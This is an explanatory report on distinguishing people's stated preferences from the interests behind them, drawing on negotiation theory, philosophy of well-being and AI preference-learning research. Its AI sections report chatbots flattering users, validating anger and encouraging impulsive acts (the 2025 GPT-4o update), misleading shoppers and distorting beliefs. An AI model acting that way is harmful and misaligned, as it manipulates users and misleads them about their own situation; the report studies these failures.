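# Reading Stated Preferences Through the Interests Behind Them

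## What is the difference between a preference and the interest behind it?

A preference ranks one option above another. In writing on negotiation, an interest is what a person is trying to secure or protect through that preference. *Getting to Yes* (1981), Roger Fisher and William Ury's negotiation handbook, gives the standard illustration. Two readers in a library quarrel over a window. One wants it open and the other wants it shut, and they cannot agree on how wide a gap to leave. The librarian asks each of them why. One wants fresh air and the other wants to avoid the draught, so she opens a window in the next room, which brings in air without a draught.

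The story is older than their book. The American management theorist Mary Parker Follett (1925), in *Constructive Conflict*, told it about herself and another reader in a small room of the Harvard Library. She wanted the window shut because the north wind was blowing on her. The other reader wanted more air and did not care which window it came through. Follett used the episode to distinguish three ways of ending a conflict. In domination, one side wins. In compromise, each side gives something up, and she expected the conflict to return in some other form because people who give up part of what they want will later try to get all of it. In integration, the two sides find an arrangement that has room for both desires. A half-open window would have been a compromise, with some wind for Follett and less air for her neighbour.

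A stated preference is what a person says she wants, such as "I want the window shut", or which of two options she says she would choose. If she shuts the window without saying anything, an observer can attribute a revealed preference to her based on that choice. Both preferences concern the window, but her interest concerns the wind, so an option nobody had mentioned, such as a different window, could serve it. Fisher and Ury call what each side asks for its position. They define interests as the needs, desires, concerns and fears that lead people to take a position.

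The library is an easy case because both readers know their reasons, give them honestly when asked, and have compatible interests. Follett also knew of harder cases, such as a wage dispute in Massachusetts. The lowest-paid women in an industry were earning about $8 or $9 a week, and two of their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. Nobody could expect such a rise at one time, so the employers learned nothing about what the women thought they ought to have. Follett concluded that an employer has to find "the real demand as against the demand put forward", and she added that people sometimes conceal the underlying motive and sometimes are not aware of it. Asking why may therefore fail, and later negotiation experiments have tested how far it helps.

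### What moves a person and what benefits her

People also commonly use "interest" to mean what is good for a person, as when they say that a pension is in someone's interest or that a trustee must act in the interest of a child. What is good for a person may be quite different from what she is trying to get.

Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes a case in which satisfying a person's preference does not seem to serve that person's interests. He imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease. Out of sympathy, he strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and when the stranger later recovers, Parfit never hears of it. Parfit finds it implausible that the recovery makes his own life go better.

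Suppose he had also given money to a hospital that treats the disease. The interest behind his preference for giving the money over keeping it is the stranger's recovery, which motivates him but does not benefit him. The difference between his interest and his benefit matters to anyone who wants to help him act on the preference. An adviser who looked for his benefit might recommend the gift with the best tax relief, or the one that would leave him most pleased with himself. If she looked for his interest, she would ask which hospital is most likely to cure the stranger.

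The donor wanted the stranger to live, and a pill that removed his sympathy would end his own distress without doing anything towards that. His case is therefore a poor fit for the objection that people only ever pursue their own good, which would make relief from distress his real aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a view of this kind, psychological hedonism, on which human beings always act in pursuit of what they think will bring them the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Even if the objection were correct, the two senses would remain distinct, because people can be wrong about what will please them.

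In this report, a person's "interest" is what she is trying to secure or protect in having a preference, whether or not it concerns herself. "Benefit" means what is good for her, even if she doesn't want it.

### Opportunities to get what one wants

Political theorists have proposed a definition that falls between interest and benefit, which came out of a dispute about whether people can be mistaken about their own interests. The political scientist J. D. B. Miller had defined an interest as a concern that a group of people visibly share, and thought it absurd that someone could have an interest without being aware of it. The philosopher Brian Barry (1964), in *The Public Interest*, answered that this conflicts with much of ordinary speech. We say that people mistake their interests, and we see no contradiction when a person opposes a measure while granting that it would be in her interests.

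Barry proposed instead that a policy, law or institution is in someone's interest if it increases her opportunities to get what she wants. The wants are her own, but whether a policy will help her satisfy them is a question of fact, and she may get it wrong. Barry thought, for example, that people can judge for themselves whether unemployment has narrowed their opportunities, but that most people's opinions about which economic policies would prevent it are likely to be worthless. His definition also allows someone to reject a policy that is in her interest because she thinks it unfair and would rather others had the gain.

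The concept of interest is attractive because it lets one correct a person about means without correcting her about ends. Barry thought it appealed to liberals because it "is indifferent to moral character and looks only at opportunities". The same concern runs through his *Political Argument* (Barry, 1965). That book introduced a distinction that became standard in political philosophy, between want-regarding principles, which take people's wants as they stand, and ideal-regarding principles, which rank some wants above others on grounds other than the wants themselves.

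Barry saw that the definition needed more work. A heavy drinker who wins a fortune on the football pools, a British betting competition, has far more opportunity to get what he wants, but his friends may fear that the money will ruin him. Barry noted that people in such cases tend to switch to the phrase "best interests", meaning that the person would be better off without the opportunities, which is already a judgement about benefit. Barry's own usage also changed. According to *Interests in Political Theory* (1983), *Political Argument* offers the definition only as a first approximation, and his later work distinguishes three versions of interests: the satisfaction of preferences, happiness, and opportunities to act along with access to material advantages.

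Barry's definition of what it is for a policy to be in someone's interests is also of limited use for interpreting a particular request. The things that most reliably meet his test are all-purpose goods such as money, health and liberty, which help with almost any want. A rule allowing readers to open windows in empty rooms would be in the interest of both people in the library, but the librarian still has to find out that one of them minds the wind.

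### Three families of theories of well-being

To say what benefits a person, we need at least a rough theory of well-being, meaning an account of what ultimately makes a life go well for the person living it. "Ultimately" excludes things that are good only for what they lead to, such as money. Philosophers usually sort these theories into the three families that Parfit set out. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, calls this scheme orthodox, though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more expansive one.

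Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. A well-known objection is the experience machine, an imagined device that would give its user any experiences she liked while she was plugged in. In the 2020 results in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, about 77% of the philosophers who answered would not enter, or leaned that way, and 13% would. These figures are weaker evidence against hedonism than they may seem, because the question was whether respondents would enter. A philosopher might believe that the machine would be best for her and still refuse for the sake of her children, in which case her motive would again differ from what benefits her.

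Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. Parfit's stranger is a problem for the simplest version, which implies that the stranger's recovery benefits Parfit even though he never learns of it. To avoid this, he counted only desires about one's own life. Heathwood objects that this excludes too much, since a devoted fan's life does seem to go better when her team wins, and he reports that the problem still has no accepted solution. Parfit raised another problem by imagining a drug that causes a strong desire every morning for another dose. The supply never runs out, and neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful. If one simply adds up fulfilled desires, addiction has improved the user's life. Parfit thought this implausible, and preferred versions that count only what a person wants for her life as a whole or for a large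 part of it.

Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, and his examples of bad things include betrayal, deception and losing liberty. Desire theorists may agree with objective list theorists on every practical case and still disagree about the explanation. They hold that deception is bad for people because they do not want it, whereas objective list theorists hold that people do not want it because it is bad for them.

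Parfit noted that the versions of hedonism and desire theory he took most seriously are purely descriptive, because they appeal to what a person prefers, or would prefer if she knew the facts. Objective list theories, by contrast, appeal directly to claims about value. So someone can hold a theory of well-being without judging anyone's ends. But anyone who adopts such a theory takes a position on which facts about a person determine how well her life goes, and philosophers disagree about which facts those are.

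### Six targets for AI

The ambiguity of "interest" carried over into work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human wishes or values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things a system could align with. The last column below applies each to a reader who tells an automated building system to shut the window.

| Target | What the system does, on Gabriel's definition | In the library |
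|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she instructs it to do | It shuts the window, whatever follows |
| Expressed intentions | What she intends it to do | It shuts the window beside her desk, which is the one she means |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | It shuts the window because she has shut it on earlier visits |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | It leaves the window open if she would want that on learning that the wind has dropped |
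| Interest or well-being | What is best for her, objectively speaking | It opens the window if fresh air is better for her, though she dislikes the draught |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | It weighs her request against the other reader's claim to air |

Gabriel moves down the list because he finds something missing at each step. Literal obedience is not enough, since King Midas got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. People can also intend foolish or harmful things. Information and good reasoning do not prevent this because, as Hume argued, they are compatible with any end, including harm to oneself. Gabriel therefore considers objective interests, including physical health, security, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. He thinks people disagree fairly little about these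 goods. But interests are not sufficient either, since theft may be in a person's interest without her being entitled to steal. He ends with values, and with the problem of finding fair principles for people who disagree about them.

Gabriel's fifth target is benefit. Like many philosophers, he equates a person's interest with her objective well-being, whereas Fisher and Ury mean the needs, desires, concerns and fears that produced her request. The table does not list interest in their sense separately. Interest in this sense overlaps with expressed intentions, since a system that identified what the reader meant might also identify why she asked. But she intends to have the window shut, and avoiding the draught is her reason. Interest also overlaps with informed preferences, since she might have preferred opening the window in the next room from the start if she had known about it. But an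 informed preference is still a ranking of options, and someone could know the ranking without knowing that it rests on a dislike of wind.

The choice of meaning affects which arguments hold. Gabriel favours his fifth target partly because a system aligned with people's interests would not assist in self-harm. That is plausible if "interests" means benefit, but it does not follow if the word means what moves a person. People are sometimes moved to hurt themselves, and a system that understood such a motive perfectly could become better at serving it. A system that pursues benefit, on the other hand, may ignore what a person wants, for example by opening the window on a shivering reader because fresh air is good for her.

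### Two questions

The library example suggests that preferences should be read through the interests that motivate them, since the librarian found a solution that bargaining over how far to open the window would not have produced. But she asked the readers for their reasons. An interpreter who guesses may be wrong, and a reader may want to keep her reasons private or may simply want that window shut.

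The other question is whether such a reading can be formalised without a theory of well-being. Formalising it means stating it precisely enough to use in preference learning, which fits a model of what people want to their comparisons, choices or statements. The librarian needed to know only what each reader wanted and what opening the other window would do. Both are matters of fact, and she could learn them without a view about pleasure, desire or objective goods. Barry's drinker is a harder case. He wants to drink, and he may also want to keep his job and his family. If the money serves one of these wants and defeats the others, an interpreter has to decide which to treat as the interest behind what he says, and it is not obvious that she can do so without a view about what would be good for him.

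## What goes wrong when preferences are taken at face value?

Taking a preference at face value means giving a person the option she asks for, or the one she usually picks, on the assumption that it will get her what she is after. It often does. If she wants the window shut because she is sitting in a draught, shutting it will usually help. But a person may be wrong about what an option will do, or choose on an impulse she later regrets. She may also say what the people around her expect, or have stopped wanting things she has no hope of getting.

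These failures need different remedies. A misinformed shopper needs correct information. For someone who scrolls on her phone past midnight, it may be enough to ask what she wants to see and give her clicks less weight. Neither remedy requires working out the interest behind the preference, so evidence that choices and ratings mislead is not automatically evidence for reading preferences through interests.

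### False beliefs about means

Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution because she wants a very sharp picture. She asks a shop's chatbot which sets have it, and the chatbot wrongly lists set A, so she says she wants set A. Her interest is the sharp picture, but she asks for the wrong set because she falsely believes it has 8K resolution.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in an experiment on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a system's answers and developers train the system to produce answers that score well. Someone who rates advice as soon as she gets it has to guess how it will turn out. Her rating reflects what Liang and colleagues call foresight value, how well she expects things to go given what she believes after the conversation. The system's answers shape those beliefs, so training can push it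 towards answers that make her too optimistic.

An alternative is to simulate what happens after the user acts on the chatbot's advice, and show the rater that outcome before collecting the rating. The simulator may still make mistakes, but it does not take the conversation as input, so the chatbot cannot raise its score by causing them.

Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings, using a larger language model in place of human raters. They then recruited 200 people for ten shopping scenarios. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked one of the chatbots about features and prices. Participants then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Afterward, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the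 product.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The utility score was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable product scored higher the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one, up to a maximum of 1. Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally before the outcome but very differently afterwards.

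This is good evidence for asking people later, when they know more. It is much weaker evidence on whether a system can discover what someone is after, because the experimenters assigned the requirements and could score each purchase against them.

People who use chatbots for their own purposes also revise their ratings, though the evidence is thin. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, gave eight people a browser extension that asked them to rate their chatbot conversations on topics such as travel and shopping. It asked again when it detected a related event, such as an emailed booking confirmation. Over two weeks it captured 182 conversations, 71 of which had a follow-up. Trust changed between the two ratings (p = 0.045), mostly downwards, and participants attributed this to checking other sources and reconsidering their options. With only eight people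 and a result so close to the usual threshold of 0.05, the study mainly shows that researchers can collect such ratings in everyday life.

### Impulses and engagement

A guest at a party has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host is deciding whether to refill it. She may love chips, or she may hope he will move the bowl away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use this case in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* to introduce a model of online platforms. They assume that the platform, like the host, sincerely wants to please, but it observes only how much people consume and treats longer sessions as a sign of greater satisfaction.

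The user in the model has an impulsive side and a considered side, and she works through a stream of posts or videos. Four quantities determine how her visit goes:

- *v* is the average value of an item to her considered side, for as long as that side is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what she could be doing instead, which she gives up with each item.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that her considered side wants to continue.
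- *p* is the chance that an item hooks her impulsive side, so that she moves on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

Her considered side wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that, further items are worth nothing to her and still cost *W*, but her impulsive side keeps her there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. If she visits at all, then, her expected session length and net value are:

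Session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

She can foresee this, so she stays away when the net value would be negative. For example, suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, and the platform makes its content steadily more moreish.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Expected items | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
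| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Each increase in engagement up to ten items makes her worse off as judged by her considered side, and beyond that she quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net value of zero.

A platform that measures only session lengths cannot tell this from an improvement. If it had left *p* at 0 and raised *q* from 0.8 to 5/6 by offering content that held her considered interest for longer, she would again have consumed six items on average, but with a net value of 6 instead of 4. Engagement and value can also rise together for a while before they diverge, if the moreish items are the ones she values more.

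The model shows how a well-meaning platform could go wrong, but it doesn't show how often platforms do. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the preferences of the user's considered side are her actual ones. That is plausible in the chips example, but less obvious for someone whose considered side is anxious about wasting time while her impulsive side is enjoying a rare evening off.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether what people engage with on Twitter, now X, differs from what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown, which it chose by predicting engagement such as replies and retweets, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed.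 Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. The algorithm therefore kept people on the site longer without showing them the political tweets they said they wanted.

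Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each participant's roughly twenty tweets by what the participant said they wanted to see. The new feed was less angry and less partisan. But almost all the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Someone who finds that result disappointing is applying a standard other than the participants' stated preferences, since the new feed gave them more of what they had said they wanted.

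The audit therefore supports relying on stated preferences rather than clicks, at least about politics. Nobody asked participants why they wanted a tweet, so the audit offers no support for inferring the interests behind their statements. It also covers a single period and a sample younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

The usefulness of stated preferences depends on what people are asked to state. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed a public dataset of 1,396 people who said how much they valued seven qualities in AI answers, such as factuality and creativity. These people then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Those who gave a quality high priority favoured models that other participants saw as strong on it, but did not favour answers that scored higher on text measures designed to capture it. Features the survey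 never mentioned, including length and formatting, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings.

Specific requests were more informative. Participants who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the request came from an earlier conversation. But personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what everyone tends to like improved them by 1.11 points. The median participant held only six conversations, so longer histories might reveal more. A developer who replaced clicks with a questionnaire about general priorities would still know little about which answer a particular person will prefer.

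### Approval of flattering answers

A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer is closer to a statement than a click is, because the person means to express approval. OpenAI found in April 2025 that such approval can mislead too. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout finished on 25 April. Its first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

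OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive user signals. It later called this the wrong decision and accepted that it was "our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

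This assessment is weak evidence about how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, because it is a company's early account of its own mistake, it includes no published figures, and the update made several changes at once. It is better evidence about the decision to launch, in which the company treated users' approval as a reason to overrule testers who had noticed a problem.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of flattery in two controlled experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In the first, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot set up either to endorse their actions or not to. Participants who talked to the flattering version were about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also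 rated its answers 9% higher in quality. In the second experiment, 804 people read answers about imaginary conflicts. They again rated the flattering answers 9% higher, and the effects on conviction and willingness to repair were larger.

Whether the chatbot's answers served these participants depends on the interest behind their requests. Someone who brought it a quarrel to get an outside opinion received a poor one and rated it highly, but the same answer may have satisfied someone who wanted comfort. Cheng and colleagues measured judgements of the conflict, intentions to repair it and opinions of the chatbot, none of which distinguishes people who wanted an opinion from people who wanted comfort.

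Waiting for the consequences, as in the shopping experiment, helps only if the person notices them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran automated classifiers on more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. The classifiers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed Claude moral judgements or personal decisions that depend on the user's own values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

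The pattern changed in the rarer cases where the transcript contained signs that the harm had happened. When people had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then feeling that it was not really theirs, they often expressed regret, and approval fell well below average. When people had adopted false beliefs, approval stayed above average. The shoppers in the hindsight study could correct their ratings because the experimenters told them whether the television had 8K resolution, but someone whom a chatbot has persuaded of a conspiracy theory gets no such correction. The data are observational, the classifiers make mistakes, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so these results cannot establish that users approved because of the distortion.

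### From preferences to well-being

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) group findings like these under the term "alignment myopia", meaning a narrow focus on what users prefer in the moment, with too little attention to longer-term consequences. They review research on four aspects of well-being (cognitive capacity, social health, emotional life, and identity and agency) and compare an immediate benefit with a possible later harm in each. For instance, a chatbot can relieve loneliness in the moment but may, over time, make the demands of human company harder to tolerate.

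The paper synthesizes other people's studies and reports no new experiment. It acknowledges that long-term effects are hard to trace to particular features of a model, because users have much else going on in their lives. It also warns against measuring long-term value by whether people keep using a service, as developers of recommendation systems often did when they tried to look beyond clicks. In the model of the two-sided user, a person may keep coming back to a service that gives her almost nothing.

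Most of the drawbacks that Denton and colleagues list are losses of benefit. Whether they also defeat someone's interest depends on the person. For example, a student might have a chatbot write her programming exercises. If she enrolled to learn, using the chatbot defeats her purpose, and an interpreter can say so without any view about what is good for her. If she enrolled just for the certificate, the lost skill counts against using the chatbot only if the skill would be good for her anyway. Denton and colleagues recognise that this raises questions of paternalism, which means overriding a person's choice for her own good. They note that standards of well-being differ between cultures, and they do not want to replace immediate preferences with one fixed conception of welfare. But a developer who trained a system on their four aspects would still have to decide how much each one matters.

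### Social pressure and deprivation

Asking people what they want, or asking again later, assumes they can answer freely. If a manager asks an employee in front of the team whether she minds working late, she may say she is happy to do it. Her answer serves her interest in staying on good terms with the manager, but working late may not serve any of her interests. A manager who takes the answer literally learns nothing about how she would like to spend her evenings.

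Pressure can distort choices as well as statements, and it can work through a mistaken idea of what other people think. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed young married men in Saudi Arabia. Most of the men privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many similar men agreed. When the researchers told some of them how common that support was, those men became more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. An observer who saw only the uninformed men's choices might have concluded that more of them objected to their wives working than really did, because some were protecting their reputations from disapproval they overestimated. Asking these men privately would have revealed more about their views than their choices did.

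Even a private and sincere answer can mislead if a person has adjusted her wants to a life of deprivation. This problem, now called adaptive preferences, is central to the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen's criticism of welfare economics. He argued that people who have long been poor or subordinate often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems within reach, because constant longing for the impossible would be unbearable. If we measure how well they are doing by how far they get what they want, we miss their deprivation.

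Sen pointed to a survey done near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with fewer than 3% of the widows, even though widows were an especially deprived group. This suggests that people can get used to a bad condition and stop reporting it as bad. The survey asked about health, not preferences, so it supports his argument only indirectly.

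Adaptive preferences are harder to correct than the other failures. A woman who has never expected medical care may have no false beliefs about what a doctor could do for her, may not be acting on impulse, and may give the same answer in private and a year later. But not every adjustment to circumstances is a failure. A pianist who injures her hand and comes to love teaching has also fitted her wants to what she can have, and few people would say that her love of teaching should count for less. Both women changed what they wanted because their options were limited, so something else must distinguish the two cases.

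Looking for the interests behind a request may help if deprivation has shrunk only the request. The woman may no longer ask for treatment yet still hope to live long enough to see her children grow up, and treatment would serve that hope. But deprivation may have shrunk the hope too. An interpreter who asked her why she wanted so little would then find no larger aim behind her answer, and could object to her situation only by saying that it was bad for her.

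## Which wants or reasons count as a person's underlying interests?

A patient who has had a cold for four days asks her doctor for antibiotics. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics act only on bacteria, so the pills won't help and may upset her stomach. Presumably she wants something other than the pills themselves. She may want to be well for a job interview on Friday, to hear that she doesn't have pneumonia, to feel that a doctor has taken her seriously, or to avoid infecting the elderly father she looks after.

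Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways of getting from a request like hers to a want or reason that deserves more weight. Most of them were trying to say what is good for a person, and they often use "interest" in that sense. Their proposals differ in whether they explain the preference she has or replace it with another. A proposal explains her preference if it identifies something that already moved her to ask for the pills, and replaces it if it identifies something she would want only after she had changed, or something she ought to want. A doctor might have good grounds for acting on either, but only an explanation identifies what the patient was trying to secure.

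### Correcting the facts and keeping the wants

The economist John Harsanyi discusses a similar patient in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1996). Ron has a bad case of pneumonia. Medication A is the best treatment, but he believes B is, so he asks for B. His actual preference, the one his choices and statements express, is for B. His informed preference, the one he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it, is for A. Harsanyi holds that ethics and welfare economics should define a person's true interests by informed preferences, a proposal close to what economists now call preference purification.

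His factual-assumptions model shows where Ron's mistake occurs. Someone deciding which of two outcomes she prefers makes assumptions about the attributes of each. Some attributes are intrinsically desirable, making an outcome worth pursuing as an end, while others are instrumentally desirable, making it a good means to some other end. How much she cares about each attribute depends on her attitudes, which her temperament, experience and social surroundings have shaped, but how far each outcome has the attribute is a question of fact. She then weighs all the attributes together. Someone choosing between two concerts might care about the music, her musical education and the chance of meeting friends, and still go to the worse concert because she cannot afford the better one.

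Suppose the patient prefers antibiotics to rest, even with an upset stomach, because she assumes that the pills will cure her by Friday and that rest will not. If the doctor corrects this assumption without changing what she cares about, her preference reverses, since she would now be getting the upset stomach for nothing. Her wish to be well by Friday stays the same. That wish explains both why she asked for the pills and why she should stop asking, so Harsanyi's account passes the test in this case.

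Some preferences don't rest on an assumption that someone could correct. Harsanyi calls a preference unreasoned if it involves little or no deliberation, and he thinks such preferences mostly come from habit, because people repeat what has satisfied them before. Colds clear up by themselves, so a patient who takes antibiotics for every cold will recover each time. She may ask for them much as Harsanyi's coffee drinker has coffee every morning, without having compared the alternatives. A means can also turn into an end, which Harsanyi calls transmutation. His example is an engineering student who takes up mathematics because it is useful and comes to enjoy it for itself. Similarly, if the patient has taken pills for every illness since childhood, she may now find it comforting just to take them. An interpreter who looked only for her original purpose, recovery, would then miss that she is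 asking today for the comfort.

Harsanyi also claims that people's basic desires are much alike, though they vary in strength. His list includes health, comfort and security, freedom to control one's own life, suitable work, friendship and love, knowledge, beauty, and acting consistently with one's moral values. Preferences differ far more, because people choose different ways of satisfying the same desire and prioritize different desires. For example, two people may both want suitable work but prefer very different jobs.

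If Harsanyi is right, an interpreter can make a fair but very general guess at what a stranger wants. Nearly all patients want to be healthy, whether they ask for antibiotics or refuse them. To offer this patient something useful, the doctor needs to know how much Friday matters to her compared with an upset stomach, and Harsanyi expects people to differ in priorities of that kind.

Harsanyi suggests two ways to work out a person's informed preferences. The first starts from her own preferences. If option A is better than option B by her own standards and she does not know it, she would probably choose A if she did. The doctor reasons this way about antibiotics. The second starts from what knowledgeable people value. If most of them value something highly and she has no interest in it, Harsanyi thinks it reasonable to assume that she would value it too if she knew more, unless some special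 difficulty would stop her from enjoying it. This second method can easily replace her preference, since what other people value may have played no part in forming it.

The phrase "relevant information" raises a further difficulty, because nobody has direct access to the correct information. Harsanyi therefore accepts that each interpreter has to use the best information she has, so two doctors who disagree about the evidence will attribute different informed preferences to the same patient. A patient who applies the definition to herself uses the beliefs that produced her request, so her informed preference comes out the same as her actual one, and she cannot detect a mistake in those beliefs by introspection.

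Harsanyi excludes some preferences as spurious. These include compulsions, such as a neurotic person's urge to wash his hands dozens of times a day, and preferences produced by self-deception, as when people talk themselves into a taste because it is fashionable. But ignoring these preferences can mean missing the interests behind them. A man who says he loves opera in order to seem sophisticated has an interest in seeming sophisticated. That interest explains what he says, and opera tickets might serve it.

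### An adviser who knows everything

Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), asks what a better-informed version of a person would advise. He imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and flawless reasoning about means and ends. This idealized version, A+, then says what he would want A to want if he were in A's position. Railton does not ask what A+ wants for himself, because A may badly need things that A+ does not, such as more information.

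Railton takes a person's good to be whatever he would have himself pursue if he properly understood his situation. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels wretched and craves a glass of milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would upset his stomach further. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who properly understands his situation, knows this. He also knows how unappealing Lonnie finds clear liquids and how quickly they would help. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want the clear liquids, so on Railton's account they are good for Lonnie. They are good for him because of facts about his body, tastes and surroundings. Lonnie-Plus's verdict follows from those facts, so he is only a way of bringing them together.

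The patient's adviser would advise her against antibiotics, and might add that the employer would gladly move the interview to Monday. Like the librarian's second window, moving the interview would serve her aim in a way she had not considered. Here Railton's account explains her preference as well as Harsanyi's does. Railton noted that "interest" was not quite the right word for what he was defining, since people speak of wants where they would not speak of interests, and he referred readers to Barry.

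It is less clear what happens if complete knowledge changes the adviser's ultimate ends. A blog post, *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), questions why Railton needs an adviser at all. If A+ gains only information and skill in choosing means, he should have the same ultimate ends as A, and one could simply ask what would best fulfil those. A commenter replied that a great deal of new information might well change a person's ends, and the blogger reported that Railton had said much the same when asked. The blogger responded with a hypothetical case in which learning every fact about snails would, for no intelligible reason, make people want to count blades of grass. That desire would have a cause but no justification, and the blogger saw no reason to defer to it.

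Another imaginary case helps show which changes in a person's ends an interpreter can accept. In *On the limits of idealized values*, a man called Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy, but Doggo is an unconscious robot built by mischievous aliens. Alfred wants Doggo's happiness for its own sake, but would stop wanting it if he knew the truth. That correction still explains his preference, because he cared about Doggo on the assumption that Doggo could be happy. The facts about snails, by contrast, don't contradict any assumption behind anyone's present wants.

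The same distinction applies to the patient. Suppose complete knowledge would give her adviser a vivid grasp of how antibiotic use breeds resistant bacteria, and the adviser would come to care about this more than about any interview. If she already cares about such harms but hasn't connected them with her pills, the adviser has identified one of her own concerns. But if she would come to care only because complete knowledge transformed her, the adviser has replaced her preference with one that may well be better but was not behind her request.

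### Filtering a person's wants through her other wants

The political philosopher Robert Goodin (1995) begins *Laundering preferences* with the problem that theories which take people's wants as they stand seem to give a sadist's pleasure the same standing as a hungry person's meal. A common response is to count all preferences and use rights to block the worst results. Goodin would rather filter the preferences before anyone adds them up, on grounds that come from the preferences themselves. This requires knowing how people rank their options, why they want what they want, what else they want, and how those wants bear on each other.

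He gives five grounds for leaving a preference out. Three concern the relation between a person's choices and her other wants:

- Her choice may misrepresent her preference, for instance because she lacks information. This covers the patient who thinks antibiotics kill viruses.
- She may have an explicit preference about her preferences. If she has told her doctor that she wants to stop reaching for pills whenever she feels ill, he can give that more weight than today's request.
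- Her preferences may imply another that she does not acknowledge. Goodin borrows Gerald Dworkin's example of a driver who understands the risks and will not wear a seat belt. Dworkin thinks it safe to predict that, given the driver's plans and commitments, there will be an inconsistency somewhere in his calculations.

The other two grounds concern life with other people. One is that people may agree to give up meddlesome preferences if others do the same. The other is that those who add up preferences out of sympathy for their fellow citizens have no reason to count a wish to make someone suffer. These may be good reasons for a government to disregard a preference, but they do not help identify the interest behind it.

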